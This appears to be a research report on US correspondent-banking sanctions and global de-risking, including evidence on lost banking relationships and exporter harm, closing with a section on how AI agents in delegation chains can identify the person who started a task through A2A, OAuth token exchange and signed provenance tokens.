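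FinCEN published its proposal on 26 February. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes this as a response to FinCEN's threat. FINMA gave no reason in its announcement, but the timing makes Willkie's explanation likely. Unlike ABLV, MBaer had a court ready to hear its appeal and a ruling that kept it open in the meantime, but a proposal in another country seems to have made the hearing pointless.

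### Orders without a comment period

FinCEN has used the fifth measure and similar powers unusually often since the start of 2025.

| Date | Target | Action |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company | Proposed ban, final in October 2025 |
| June 2025 | CIBanco, Intercam and Vector, three Mexican financial firms | Orders, in effect from October 2025 |
| November 2025 | Transactions involving ten Mexican gambling establishments | Proposed ban |
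| February 2026 | MBaer | Proposed ban |
| June 2026 | H-Pay Service, as part of Huione Group | Proposed extension of the Huione ban |
| September 2026 | The Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state bank | Proposed ban |
| October 2026 | Sub-agents of the A7 Network, a shadow banking network | Proposed ban on transfers |

In late 2026 FinCEN also issued an order cutting off MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange.

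The Mexican orders matter most for the argument about hearings. They rest on the 2024 FEND Off Fentanyl Act, which lets the Treasury act against institutions it connects with opioid trafficking. McDermott's *FinCEN bars transfers with three Mexico financial firms* explains that FinCEN can use this power by order, without publishing a proposal or inviting comments. The orders banned transfers to and from the three firms, not just correspondent accounts. Mexico's authorities took over the management of CIBanco and Intercam the day after FinCEN announced the orders.

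CIBanco sued in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *CIBanco Says Treasury Opioid Order Will Destroy Its Business* (2025), the bank called the order a "death penalty" in its complaint and said the accusations were too vague to answer. It withdrew the suit within days. Mayer Brown (2025) attributes the withdrawal to FinCEN's decision to postpone the ban until 20 October, whereas Mexico Business News' *CIBanco Drops Lawsuit Against US Treasury, FinCEN* (2025) reports that CIBanco cited the damage the allegations had done to its business. No court ruled on whether FinCEN could issue the order without hearing the bank.

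The postponements weaken the case for skipping the comment period. FinCEN announced the orders on 25 June and they took effect nearly four months later, which left time for the 30-day comment period that it later gave Banque Misr. FinCEN had a decent reason to delay the ban, since a sudden one could have hurt depositors while Mexican authorities were dealing with the banks. But the same concern is a reason to hear from the bank before announcing a ban, because the announcement itself does damage. In April 2026 FinCEN had to amend the CIBanco order so that Mexico could make the payments needed to liquidate the bank, according to Willkie's *FinCEN amends order to support Mexico's liquidation of CIBanco* (2026).

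Recent proposals also target part of a bank rather than the whole. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) covers five branches in the United Arab Emirates, which FinCEN linked to 103 suspected Iranian front companies and about $1.8 billion in transactions. It excludes the parent bank in Egypt and its branches elsewhere. This avoids affecting customers who had nothing to do with the Emirati business, but it leaves a nested route open. If the parent has a New York account, the Emirati branches could try to send their payments through it, and the New York bank would have to distinguish those payments from the parent's own when both arrive from the same respondent.

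Other proposals cover parties that aren't banks. The gambling proposal treats payments involving ten businesses as a class of transactions. The law firm Cooley, in *FinCEN's NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311*, sees this as part of a continuing expansion of the power. *Treasury Targets A7 Network Shadow Banking Ring Used by Iran* (2026) describes a proposed ban on transfers that involve the network's sub-agents. Screening for people or companies who act for a network is harder than screening for a bank, because a payment message has a standard place for the banks' names but none to show that a sender is acting for a network.

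Huione shows how soon a list of names can need revising. FinCEN's ban on the group became final in October 2025. Eight months later, FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) proposed adding H-Pay Service to the group and covering any "successor entity". The successor clause would extend the ban to a new company that takes over the business, without another round of rulemaking. An American bank would still have to recognise the successor, and it cannot learn who used to own the business from a payment message that carries only the new name.

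## De-risking and who paid for it

Section 311 lets the US government name a bank that correspondents must cut off. Correspondents have also dropped many banks that no government had accused of anything. Regulators call it de-risking when a correspondent ends or restricts relationships with whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it.

Whether closing an account counts as de-risking depends on how and why the correspondent chose whom to drop. The New York bank de-risks if it decides that the regional bank's country is dangerous and closes the account of every bank there without looking at how good each bank's controls are. It is not de-risking if it closes the regional bank's account because of what it knows about that customer, such as three ignored requests for information, or if it leaves the region because fees there no longer cover staff salaries.

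Many account closures have both commercial and compliance reasons. An account may earn enough to cover its ordinary running costs but not the cost of careful checks, so the correspondent can truthfully say that it closed the account for commercial reasons. This makes de-risking hard to count. The available statistics show how many relationships ended but not why, so they also include accounts that deserved to be closed and relationships that ended because the market had too little business.

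### Why closing an honest bank's account can pay

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, describe the correspondent's decision as a trade-off. The more a bank spends on checking a customer, the less it can expect to lose to regulatory penalties, so it looks for the level of checking that minimizes the total cost. If regulators come to see the customer's country as riskier, that minimum rises and may exceed the revenue from the customer.

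Suppose, for illustration, that the regional bank's account earns the New York bank $100,000 a year before due diligence costs, and that a serious failure would lead to a $500 million fine.

| Choice | Earnings | Due diligence | Yearly chance of the fine | Expected fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the account with basic checks | $100,000 | $30,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $100,000 | −$30,000 |
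| Keep the account with thorough checks | $100,000 | $80,000 | 1 in 12,500 | $40,000 | −$20,000 |
| Close the account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thorough checks are worth their cost, but the New York bank does better by closing the account. This can be true even if 9,990 of the regional bank's 10,000 customers are honest. The $100,000 already includes the fees from their payments, and their honesty does not reduce the fine for what the other ten do. With thorough checks, the New York bank would break even only if the chance of a fine fell to 1 in 25,000. The same calculation applies to every similar bank in the country, so the New York bank may close all their accounts without examining any of them.

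The result depends heavily on how likely the bank thinks it is to be fined. US agencies have said that the largest penalties generally follow sustained and serious violations. If that means a careful bank's chance of a fine is one in a million, the expected fine falls to $500, and the bank earns $19,500 a year by keeping the account with thorough checks.

Checks can cost a lot compared with the business they protect. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank's estimate that enhanced due diligence could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that typically cost no more than £2,400 to maintain.

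The New York bank also has no reason to count other people's losses. If closing the account cost each of the regional bank's 10,000 customers $50 a year, they would together lose $500,000 a year so that the New York bank could avoid an expected loss of $20,000.

### How many relationships ended

The main figures come from SWIFT messages. In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) article, Rice and von Peter (2020) count active correspondents separately for each corridor, meaning payments from one country to another. If banks in Fiji send payment messages to three banks in the United States and two in Australia, Fiji has five active correspondents across those two corridors.

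Worldwide, the number of active correspondents fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, and corridors fell from 10,800 to 9,800. The World Council of Credit Unions (WOCCU), citing CPMI data, reported that the total fall in relationships had reached about 25 percent by 2020. The World Bank (2024) put the average global decline over a decade at 30 percent. CPMI ended its annual reviews with the data for 2022.

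Between 2011 and 2018, every region lost correspondents, from 12 percent in Northern America to 30 percent in Latin America. Oceania was also among the worst affected. Places widely designated as offshore financial centres lost 11 percentage points more than others, which matters for several small Caribbean economies that depend on offshore finance.

Correspondent relationships have fallen far more in the Pacific islands than in the world as a whole. They have dropped by 60 percent there since 2011, according to the World Bank's *Safeguarding financial lifelines in the Pacific* (2025). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) gives changes by country from 2011 to 2022.

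| Country | Correspondent relationships | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | −78% | +74% | +149% |
| Fiji | −66% | +43% | +61% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +38% | +14% |
| Solomon Islands | −57% | +30% | +641% |
| Papua New Guinea | −56% | +126% | −26% |
| Samoa | −52% | +39% | +278% |
| Tonga | −49% | +28% | −33% |

All seven countries lost about half or more of their correspondent relationships, yet all seven made more payments. Payments also grew worldwide while the number of relationships fell. Fewer banks can evidently handle more payments, so the number of relationships is a poor measure of how much business a country has lost.

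The number of correspondent relationships a country has left is a better measure of its exposure to the next closure than the number it has lost. CPMI's *New correspondent banking data* reported that most jurisdictions had more than 100 active relationships. A drop from 200 to 150 may have little effect, but a country that drops from two to one has no alternative if the last bank leaves. In 2024, Nauru and the Marshall Islands both faced the imminent exit of their last international bank, according to The Star's *World Bank approves $68 million cross-border bank lifeline for remote Pacific Islands* (2024). The newspaper also reported that money sent home by workers abroad contributes more than 40 percent of GDP in many Pacific countries.

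### Penalties, profit, sanctions and confusion

The timing of the retreat suggests that fear of penalties played a part. BNP Paribas had set aside $1.1 billion for legal costs before its $8.9 billion penalty in June 2014, so the size of the penalty surprised even the bank. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) measured how unevenly active correspondents were spread across corridors, and found that this hardly changed until 2014 and then became steadily more uneven. But banks were already cutting relationships before then, so the penalty may have sped up the retreat but cannot have started it.

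Correspondents and respondents give somewhat different reasons for the decline in correspondent relationships. Rice and von Peter cite a survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities. About 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because their business strategy changed, and about a third because the relationships were no longer profitable, whether because of due diligence or for other economic reasons. About 22 percent cited compliance or reputation. Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 respondent banks in 28 economies and asked for the main reason. Of these banks, 37 percent said the business did not justify the cost of extra due diligence, 32 percent named stricter enforcement, and only 3 percent named weaker demand from their customers.

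Both groups' answers may be self-serving. A correspondent may prefer to describe a fearful decision as a strategic one, and a respondent may prefer to blame regulators rather than its own poor controls. But both surveys suggest that low profit and fear of penalties reinforce each other. Penalties push correspondents to spend more on checks, and the extra cost is hardest to recover from small accounts because they bring in the least.

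Rice and von Peter also compared losses across countries. Repeated listing by FATF as high risk was associated with a loss of correspondents about 20 percentage points larger, in a sample where the average loss was 24 percent. Perceived corruption was the most consistent predictor among the risk measures, while countries with growing economies and trade kept more of their correspondents. Banks therefore withdrew selectively, and some of that withdrawal was what regulators wanted. But national figures do not show whether correspondents dropped the worst banks in a corrupt country or withdrew from the country as a whole. Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary, and it shows correlations with the losses rather than their causes.

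A country's years on the US sanctions list did not predict a greater loss of correspondent banks. Congo and South Sudan gained correspondents despite long-standing sanctions. Syria and North Korea lost some, but they were also on FATF's high-risk list. Sanctions may have had a bigger effect through the fines for breaking them, which frightened banks with no business in the sanctioned countries.

Confusion over "know your customer's customer" is harder to assess, because nobody has measured it separately from the fear of penalties. FATF and the US agencies tried to clear it up in 2015 and 2016. If confusion had been the main cause, the decline in correspondent relationships should have slowed soon after, but relationships, which fell by about 3 percent a year on average between 2011 and 2018, fell by another 4 percent in 2020. Banks may not have believed the clarifications, but that would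 reflect fear of penalties rather than confusion about their duties.

The best-supported explanation for de-risking is that compliance became too expensive to justify keeping small accounts, and large penalties made banks less willing to cut compliance spending. Weak controls and corruption then made some countries' accounts look especially costly.

### Exporters whose banks lost correspondents

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Borchert and colleagues, who studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They used surveys of local banks to learn which had lost correspondents and when, and branch locations to find the towns affected. They matched each exporter in those towns with a similar one from the same country and industry, in a town where no bank had yet lost a correspondent. The resulting sample had 23,751 firms in 706 towns and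 cities.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed rather than how well each was doing. If exports fell by 10 percent in unaffected towns and 30 percent in affected ones, it attributes only the extra 20 percentage points to the loss of correspondent banks.

| Outcome | Soon after the loss | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exporting | 3.8 percentage points lower | 35.2 points lower after four years |
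| Value of exports | No clear change | 53.2% lower after two years |
| Number of employees | 3.3% lower within a year | 11.8% lower after four years |

If 80 of every 100 comparable firms were still exporting after four years, for example, only about 45 of every 100 in affected towns would be. Firms gradually sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports. The fall in export value includes firms that stopped exporting. A later version of the study (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*) reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed.

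These effects are surprisingly large given that a firm could in principle move to another bank in the same town, but moving may have been difficult because, on average, about 60 percent of the branches in an affected town belonged to banks that had lost a correspondent. Borchert and colleagues also repeated the analysis using each firm's main bank, where they knew it. In that analysis, the immediate fall in the probability of exporting was 5.1 percentage points, somewhat larger than before, as one would expect if the loss of correspondents caused it.

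The finding is open to some doubt, because a bank that loses its correspondents may have other troubles that hurt its customers. The study controls for differences in local banks' capital and lending, but not for every such trouble. With one of its two statistical methods, exporters in affected towns were already doing slightly better before the loss, so the groups may not have been perfectly comparable. The study also cannot separate honest exports from sham ones invented by launderers, though sham exports are unlikely to explain a fall of half.

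The comparison may also understate the damage. Exporters in unaffected towns became slightly less likely to export when more firms in their industry lost access, perhaps because foreign buyers moved their orders to another country. Across 17 countries in emerging Europe, exports and imports grew more slowly where more correspondents had left.

### Countries on the grey list

FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps in their controls. If banks de-risk by country, payments should fall when a country joins the list. Collin and colleagues tested this with SWIFT's monthly counts of customer payments from 2004 to mid-2014. Payments to a listed country fell by 7 to 10 percent, but payments from it did not change consistently.

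This pattern does not fit de-risking very well. A country that loses correspondents should find it harder both to send and to receive money. A fall only in payments received looks more like banks abroad refusing certain payments, perhaps rightly in some cases. The decline was greater in payments from countries with weak controls, perhaps because banks there could not check payments cheaply. Collin and colleagues had expected American banks, and banks in other countries with strong controls, to cut back the most. They did find a decline in payments from countries whose large international banks had branches in the United States, which gives some support to the idea that American enforcement also affects foreign banks.

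The fall in payments had little visible effect on the wider economy. Collin and colleagues found only weak signs of lower exports and no statistically significant fall in remittances, the money migrants send home. They report that in earlier work, Kudrle found little effect of listing on bank flows to 38 tax havens in the early 2000s, and Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on foreign banks' claims. Farías and Almeida, however, found less foreign investment relative to GDP in a small sample of Latin American and Caribbean countries.

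These studies may have missed the worst period. Kudrle's data come from years when enforcement was mild, and Balakina and colleagues used annual net figures, in which increases and decreases can cancel out. Collin and colleagues' data end around the time of BNP's penalty. But Rice and von Peter, whose data run to 2018, also found that a short time on FATF's list had at most a weak effect on the loss of correspondents.

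### The price of sending money home

Price data help explain why a listing can have so little effect. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, analysed 304,517 prices from 2012 to 2023 for sending $200 or $500 abroad. The World Bank collects these prices partly by having people pose as customers.

Sending money to countries on FATF's list that had committed to reform cost 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less than sending it to unlisted countries. Sending it to listed countries without such a commitment cost 0.4 to 0.6 points more, or about 80 cents to $1.20 on a $200 transfer. Stebunovs argues that payment companies already know which countries are risky, so they learn from a listing only whether the government intends to improve. Rice and von Peter's results fit this explanation, since countries that were listed repeatedly lost many more correspondent banks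 than countries that were listed briefly.

Strong law enforcement lowered prices by 0.46 percentage points for transfers from low-risk countries and raised them by 0.42 points for transfers from high-risk ones. Where enforcement is weak, companies have little reason to check customers carefully and can charge everyone similar prices. Strong enforcement forces them to pay for checks, and customers in risky countries bear more of the cost. Stebunovs used a general index of the rule of law because he had no direct measure of anti-money-laundering enforcement across countries, which makes this result less certain.

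The average price of sending a remittance fell from 6.99 percent of the amount sent in 2012–13 to 5.14 percent in 2022–23, even as de-risking led correspondent banks to leave. It might have fallen further if more of them had stayed. Rice and von Peter found that prices generally fell less in countries that lost more correspondents, and that every country where prices rose had lost some. Price surveys cover only the services still on offer, so they miss the harm to people who no longer have access to one.

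Banks felt the change more directly. Respondent banks that kept their access to correspondent banking told Borchert and colleagues that its cost had risen by an average of 35 percent between 2017 and 2019.

### Whether the payments went somewhere worse

Critics of de-risking often argue that it defeats its own purpose by pushing payments into deeper nesting or out of the regulated system. ABLV's dollar payments moved into deeper nesting after American banks closed its accounts, and the correspondent network makes such rerouting easy. Rice and von Peter used records of deposits between banks to estimate how payments could travel between nearly 46,000 pairs of countries. At least 14 percent of the pairs had a direct link, another 74 percent could connect through one other country, and 6 percent through two. Corridors between countries disappeared at only about half the rate of correspondents,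 so most countries that lost correspondent banks kept some route.

The existence of a possible route does not prove that payments took it. Borchert and colleagues report that the American and German share of correspondents fell from 73 to 60 percent between 2013 and 2019. They also report that banks elsewhere only partly filled the gap, which made chains longer and more expensive. However, they do not measure chain length, and CPMI's data cannot identify the chains.

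Collin and colleagues tried to test for rerouting directly. They checked whether intermediate countries sent more payments on to countries with strong controls as more of the countries paying those intermediaries joined the grey list. These payments at first appeared to increase, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for each country's existing trend. They could see only one leg of each payment's journey, so the test could easily have missed rerouting that did occur.

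There is even less evidence of a shift to unregulated channels. Rice and von Peter point out that most countries received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012 despite losing correspondents, and suggest that some of the money may have come through cash networks or crypto-assets. It could equally have come through the remaining banks. They also note that countries perceived as more corrupt receive more $100 bills, but people there have many reasons to want dollars. In the South Pacific, the number of payments through banks rose in all seven countries in the table, which is hard to reconcile with a large-scale move away from banks, even if longer chains inflated the count.

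Deeper nesting is therefore a reasonable inference, but nobody has measured it. The claim about unregulated channels is closer to a guess. Both are more plausible for a country with one or two correspondents left than for one with a hundred.

### Remedies and their state in 2026

Regulators first tried to reassure banks. They issued the clarifications of 2015 and 2016, and in January 2026 the Basel Committee advised against unnecessary de-risking. The decline continued after the first clarifications, though it might have been faster without them. In the illustrative calculation, guidance helps only if it lowers the New York bank's estimate of its chance of being fined. A guideline is weak evidence that a fine is unlikely when bankers remember an $8.9 billion penalty.

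Shared registries reduce the cost of checking instead. If a registry cut the cost of thorough checks from $80,000 to $50,000, the New York bank would expect to make $10,000 a year by keeping the account. Rice and von Peter describe SWIFT's registry, a platform for African institutions called Mansa that launched in 2018, and a JPMorgan network through which more than 400 banks shared customer information. They also cite India's digital identity system, which has made it cheaper for banks to take on customers. They do not measure whether any of these kept a correspondent account open. A registry also cannot do much to help a bank with bad controls, and it makes those controls easier to see.

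The Pacific has the most ambitious public scheme. In August 2024 the World Bank approved a project, now worth $68 million, to preserve the islands' correspondent banking links. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a planned back-up service, for which the Forum, a regional organisation of governments, will hire a commercial provider to offer temporary correspondent services. A local bank can apply if it has lost a correspondent in an important currency and meets agreed anti-money-laundering standards. The provider will then monitor the bank and help it improve its controls.

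Four financial institutions offered to provide the service, three were shortlisted, and a contract was planned for June 2026. Late that month, the project's steering committee was still discussing the provider, according to Fiji Sun's *Pacific leaders move to protect international banking links*. The Forum's secretary general, Baron Waqa, said its project office was staffed and could "hopefully" start on individual countries' problems, as PINA's *Forum expands effort to tackle Correspondent Banking challenges across Pacific* (2026) reported. Nearly two years after the project's approval, the back-up apparently had not yet carried a payment.

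Other parts of the project aim to stop more banks from leaving. The World Bank is developing an index of how well each country could withstand the loss of a correspondent, and Samoa was the first of four pilot countries to submit its data. The Forum has invited bids to study a shared Pacific payment system. The Asian Development Bank is supporting digital identity in Fiji and more uniform rules across the region. Uniform rules could spare correspondents from learning a different set for each small market. The bank's director general for the Pacific, Emma Veve, acknowledged that the region has fewer banks than ten years ago (reported in Komai 2026).

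Public money makes sense here because the losses from a closure fall mostly on people the correspondent has no reason to consider. In the illustrative calculation, a subsidy of a little over $20,000 a year would keep the account open and spare the regional bank's customers a $500,000 loss. But the Pacific provider will have to comply with the same laws as the correspondents that left, so it will need to turn away banks with inadequate controls. The islands most at risk of losing their last correspondent may be the ones whose banks find it hardest to qualify.

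## What an agent can learn about who started its task

A correspondent bank can expect a payment message to name the sender, because the travel rule requires it. No such general rule covers the tasks that AI agents pass to each other. An agent may receive a few sentences that another company's agent wrote after reading someone else's differently worded instructions. The person or organisation whose request started the task is the upstream principal, and the agents that pass the task along form a delegation chain.

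### An order for laboratory supplies

Suppose a chemistry lecturer asks her personal assistant agent, which a software company runs, to buy some supplies. The assistant cannot order chemicals, so it asks a procurement agent belonging to a purchasing company that serves many universities and small firms. The procurement agent then asks a supplier's agent for the goods. One of the items is acetone, an ordinary solvent that illicit drug makers also use, so the supplier has a reason to care who wants it and why.

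| Message | Content | What the sender left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer to assistant | 20 litres of acetone and a set of flasks for the undergraduate teaching lab, for at most $900, at the university's chemical store by Friday | Nothing |
| Assistant to procurement agent | 20 litres of acetone and a set of flasks, for at most $900, at the university's chemical store by Friday | The lecturer's name and the teaching lab |
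| Procurement agent to supplier's agent | 60 litres of acetone, at the purchasing company's depot by Thursday | The university, the price limit, the flasks, and the fact that three clients' orders make up the total |

Each agent passed on what the next one needed for its part of the job, and nobody lied. The lecturer may be glad that a chemical supplier does not have her name.

The supplier's agent can check that the last message came from the purchasing company, because that company has an account with the supplier. It cannot check anything about the lecturer's original request or the assistant's hand-off to the procurement agent, or even tell that they happened. It therefore cannot tell whether the purchasing company wants the 60 litres of acetone for itself or is ordering for someone else.

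### What A2A authenticates

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents from different companies a common format for such requests. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026. If the procurement agent and the supplier's agent use it, the order goes roughly as follows:

1. The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that describes what its agent can do and which credentials it accepts.
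2. The procurement agent reads the card and obtains one of those credentials by some process outside the protocol.
3. It sends its message over an encrypted connection, with the credential in the header of the web request.
4. The supplier's agent checks the credential and opens a task, which has an identifier and a status that both sides can follow.

Under A2A, the supplier's agent must authenticate every request, and the procurement agent should check the supplier's server certificate. A2A therefore authenticates the two ends of one connection. According to A2A's 2025 guide for companies, the messages themselves do not identify the user or the calling software, so the web connection has to establish their identity.

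The message format has no field for earlier parties either. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, lists every field in a message: identifiers for the message and its task, references to other tasks, a role, the content, a list of extensions and free-form metadata. The role doesn't show whether a person wrote the message, because every message from a calling agent has the role "user". No field names the operation that the caller wants, so the supplier's agent has to work out from the text whether "60 litres of acetone by Thursday" is an order or a request for a quote.

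Companies can add what the format lacks by defining an extension that puts the lecturer's name in the metadata, or by agreeing to use credentials that name her. A2A allows both but requires neither, and under its guidance on extensions, agents should treat data from outside parties as untrusted.

Version 1.0 of A2A requires authentication and allows companies to sign their Agent Cards, so the claim in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) that A2A does not verify agent identity at all is too strong for that version. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the cards are self-declared, so a dishonest company can publish any description of its agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that someone could copy a trusted company's card and change only the address to which other agents send their work. A valid signature would show that nobody had altered the card since it was signed,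 but the procurement agent must still decide whether it trusts the company that holds the key.

A2A can also carry a question back up the chain. Suppose the supplier requires a responsible person to approve any order above 50 litres. The supplier's agent can pause the task and ask for authorisation. If the procurement agent cannot give it, that agent can pause its own task and ask the assistant. The assistant can then ask the lecturer, who ordered 20 litres, whether she approves an order for 60.

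The protocol does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The working draft forbids agents from treating the pause itself as permission, or assuming that an approval covers later messages about the same task. Ghumare adds that if the approval comes back down the chain as a credential, every agent along the way can read it. The lecturer's side should instead send it to the supplier's agent through a separate secure channel, which is awkward when neither side knew the other existed.

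### Token exchange and signed mandates

OAuth is the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may use your account. A server gives the app a token, which is a credential with limited permissions. An extension called token exchange lets software swap one token for another when it acts on someone's behalf, and the new token can record a chain of acting parties. In the example, the supplier's agent might receive a token with these entries:

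- subject: the lecturer;
- current actor: the procurement agent;
- earlier actor, nested inside the entry for the current one: the assistant.

If the supplier trusts the server that issued the token, it now knows who the lecturer is and which agents have acted for her. The nested entries record the original chain, as Muruaga (2026) correctly notes in *Bounded Agents*, although Prakash writes that token exchange leaves no such record. The entries provide this record only if the issuing server includes them each time.

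Muruaga objects that recording a chain does not limit the permissions passed along it. The token could list all three parties and still let the procurement agent do everything the lecturer allowed the assistant to do. A server can issue a token with fewer permissions, but the standard specifies no way to calculate a reduction at each hop.

The bigger difficulty in this example is that the three companies do not share a server. AGNTCY explains that someone usually has to register each agent with each partner's server and manage a secret for it. Forty purchasing companies, each with one agent that dealt with 50 suppliers, would need 2,000 registrations. A proposed alternative lets an agent use a web address as its identifier and publish its keys there, so a supplier can look them up without registering the agent first.

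Ghumare describes Google Cloud and PayPal's work on payment authorisation as running alongside A2A, not inside it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. A buyer who is present signs a mandate for the exact goods and price, while one who will be away signs a mandate that sets conditions in advance, such as a price limit.

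If a mandate from the lecturer for up to $900 of supplies reached the supplier, it would be good evidence that she had agreed to the purchase. But the purchasing company may well pay from its own account and bill the university later. The supplier would then see a mandate from the purchasing company, or none at all.

### How a provenance token works

Several researchers have proposed a signed record that stays with the task from the beginning. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes one of the simpler designs, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to calculate a value from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the value fits the text. If someone changes even one character of the text, the check fails.

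In the example, the software company that runs the assistant could issue the token:

1. The lecturer approves the task. The software company creates a token with an identifier for her, her instruction in ordinary words, and limits such as which tools the agents may use and how many hops the task may make. It adds an expiry time, 24 hours later by default, and an identifier for the session, then signs all of this.
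2. The assistant adds a hop to the token. The hop has a number, the assistant's identifier, the time, a short summary of what the assistant is about to do, and a new signature.
3. The procurement agent checks the token, adds a hop of its own and sends the token to the supplier's agent with the order.
4. The supplier's agent checks the whole token before it accepts the order.

Each new signature covers everything before it. If *s*₀ is the first signature, *h*₁ to *hₙ*₋₁ are the earlier hops with their signatures, and *hₙ* is the new hop without one, then

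*sₙ* = Sign(*s*₀, *h*₁, …, *hₙ*₋₁, *hₙ*).

If the procurement agent removed the assistant's hop or reworded the assistant's summary, the signature on the procurement agent's own hop would no longer match. A bank that strips a name from a payment message leaves no such trace.

The recipient checks that it supports the token's version, that the token has not expired, that the first signature is valid, that the hop numbers have no gaps or repeats, that every hop's signature is valid, that the chain is within its maximum length, and that the session is the current one. It can do this offline because it needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time. Dalugoda puts the time for checking a ten-hop chain at under two milliseconds.

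The supplier's agent would learn much more than it does from A2A alone. However, the first version of the protocol signs every hop with the issuer's key, so a signature on the procurement agent's hop proves that someone with the software company's key recorded it, not that the procurement agent made it. This is also awkward between companies, because the software company must either sign each hop on request or give the purchasing company its private key, which would let the purchasing company invent approvals from the lecturer. Dalugoda plans to give each agent its own key in the next version.

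The seven checks can also miss an agent that adds nothing to the token. If the procurement agent passes the order to a broker's agent, which forwards the token to the supplier's agent unchanged, every signature is still valid. The supplier's agent would detect this only by comparing the credential of the agent that called it with the last hop in the token, which is not one of the seven checks.

The value of the lecturer's identifier depends on the issuer. Any organisation can issue these tokens without registering anywhere, and the identifier can be an arbitrary code such as "user 48213". Dalugoda recommends a code when the recipient does not need a name. This protects the lecturer's privacy, and the supplier could still ask the software company about user 48213 if something went wrong, but it could not check the code against a list of banned buyers. An agent also cannot delete the lecturer's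 details partway along the chain, because the first signature would then fail.

### Narrowing permissions at each hop

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol records what the lecturer allowed but does not enforce it. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol does both. The first entry in its token sets out what the agents may do, how much they may spend, how many times they may delegate the task and when the permission ends. Each agent that delegates the task adds an entry, signed with its own key, that names the next agent and records the reason for the hand-off. An entry can keep or reduce the previous entry's permissions but cannot add to them.

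The lecturer's token might allow searching and ordering, with a $900 limit. The assistant could pass on both permissions, and the procurement agent could pass on only the right to fill an order for acetone, with a $300 limit. If the procurement agent wrote $1,000 instead, or added the right to open a credit account, the supplier's agent would reject the token.

The spending limit applies to each token separately, so the procurement agent could give three suppliers tokens for $900 each, and all three would be valid. Another system has to add up the spending, because the protocol does not keep a running total.

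Prakash measured how much time the token added when one agent delegated a task to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Creating, extending and checking the token took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2,749, or 0.086 percent. The test had only ten runs, and it left out network delays because it ran on a single computer. Even if the overhead were 20 times larger, it would be under 2 percent of the total, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to do without such a token.

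Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts.

| Attack | Agent Identity Protocol | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a permission that nobody delegated | Rejected | Rejected |
| Present an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Alter the token | Rejected | Rejected |
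| Delegate more times than the token allows | Rejected | Accepted |
| Delegate without giving a purpose | Rejected | Accepted |

The result shows that the software applies its own rules, which is a useful but modest finding. Repeating a fixed attack 100 times adds little to trying it once. The two attacks that only the new protocol stopped break rules that ordinary tokens do not have. An agent can satisfy the purpose rule by writing almost anything, because the check only requires a non-empty field. Prakash did not compare the protocol with a full OAuth system, and does not claim that it stops an agent from misusing permissions it has.

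### When someone steals a key

These schemes assume that companies keep their private keys secret. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines what happens when a key is stolen. Suppose a thief steals the purchasing company's key and signs a record stating that the lecturer's assistant delegated an order to the procurement agent. If only the company that receives a task has to sign the hand-off, this false record looks genuine. Liu and Yu propose requiring both companies to sign, so that the thief would also need the software company's key.

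Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks through a small working system in which one agent found another through A2A. All 30 signed chains passed the full check. They also signed a false claim with only the receiving company's key, and the system rejected it. The average task took 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without the signed records. Two companies that collude can still sign a false hand-off. A verifier also needs a trusted list of companies and their keys, with restricted entry, because otherwise a thief could add an invented company.

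The design also has each company sign a digital fingerprint of what its agent sends. In the laboratory order, an investigator who had the messages from the assistant and the procurement agent could use these signatures to prove which company sent which text, and so find out where the university's name disappeared. The supplier's agent would not have had that evidence when it accepted the order.

### Standards and adoption in late 2026

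More than 150 organisations backed A2A by April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, according to Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?*, which cites the Linux Foundation. But there is no count of how many organisations run it between companies. Ghumare notes that A2A still has no standard registry of agents, so each company has to build or buy its own.

Provenance is much less advanced. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and concluded in April 2026 that no production-ready standard could trace a chain of several agents back to a person in a way that every service along it could check. Proposals to fill this gap have made uneven progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards:

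- Dalugoda submitted the Human Delegation Provenance protocol there as an individual draft in early 2026.
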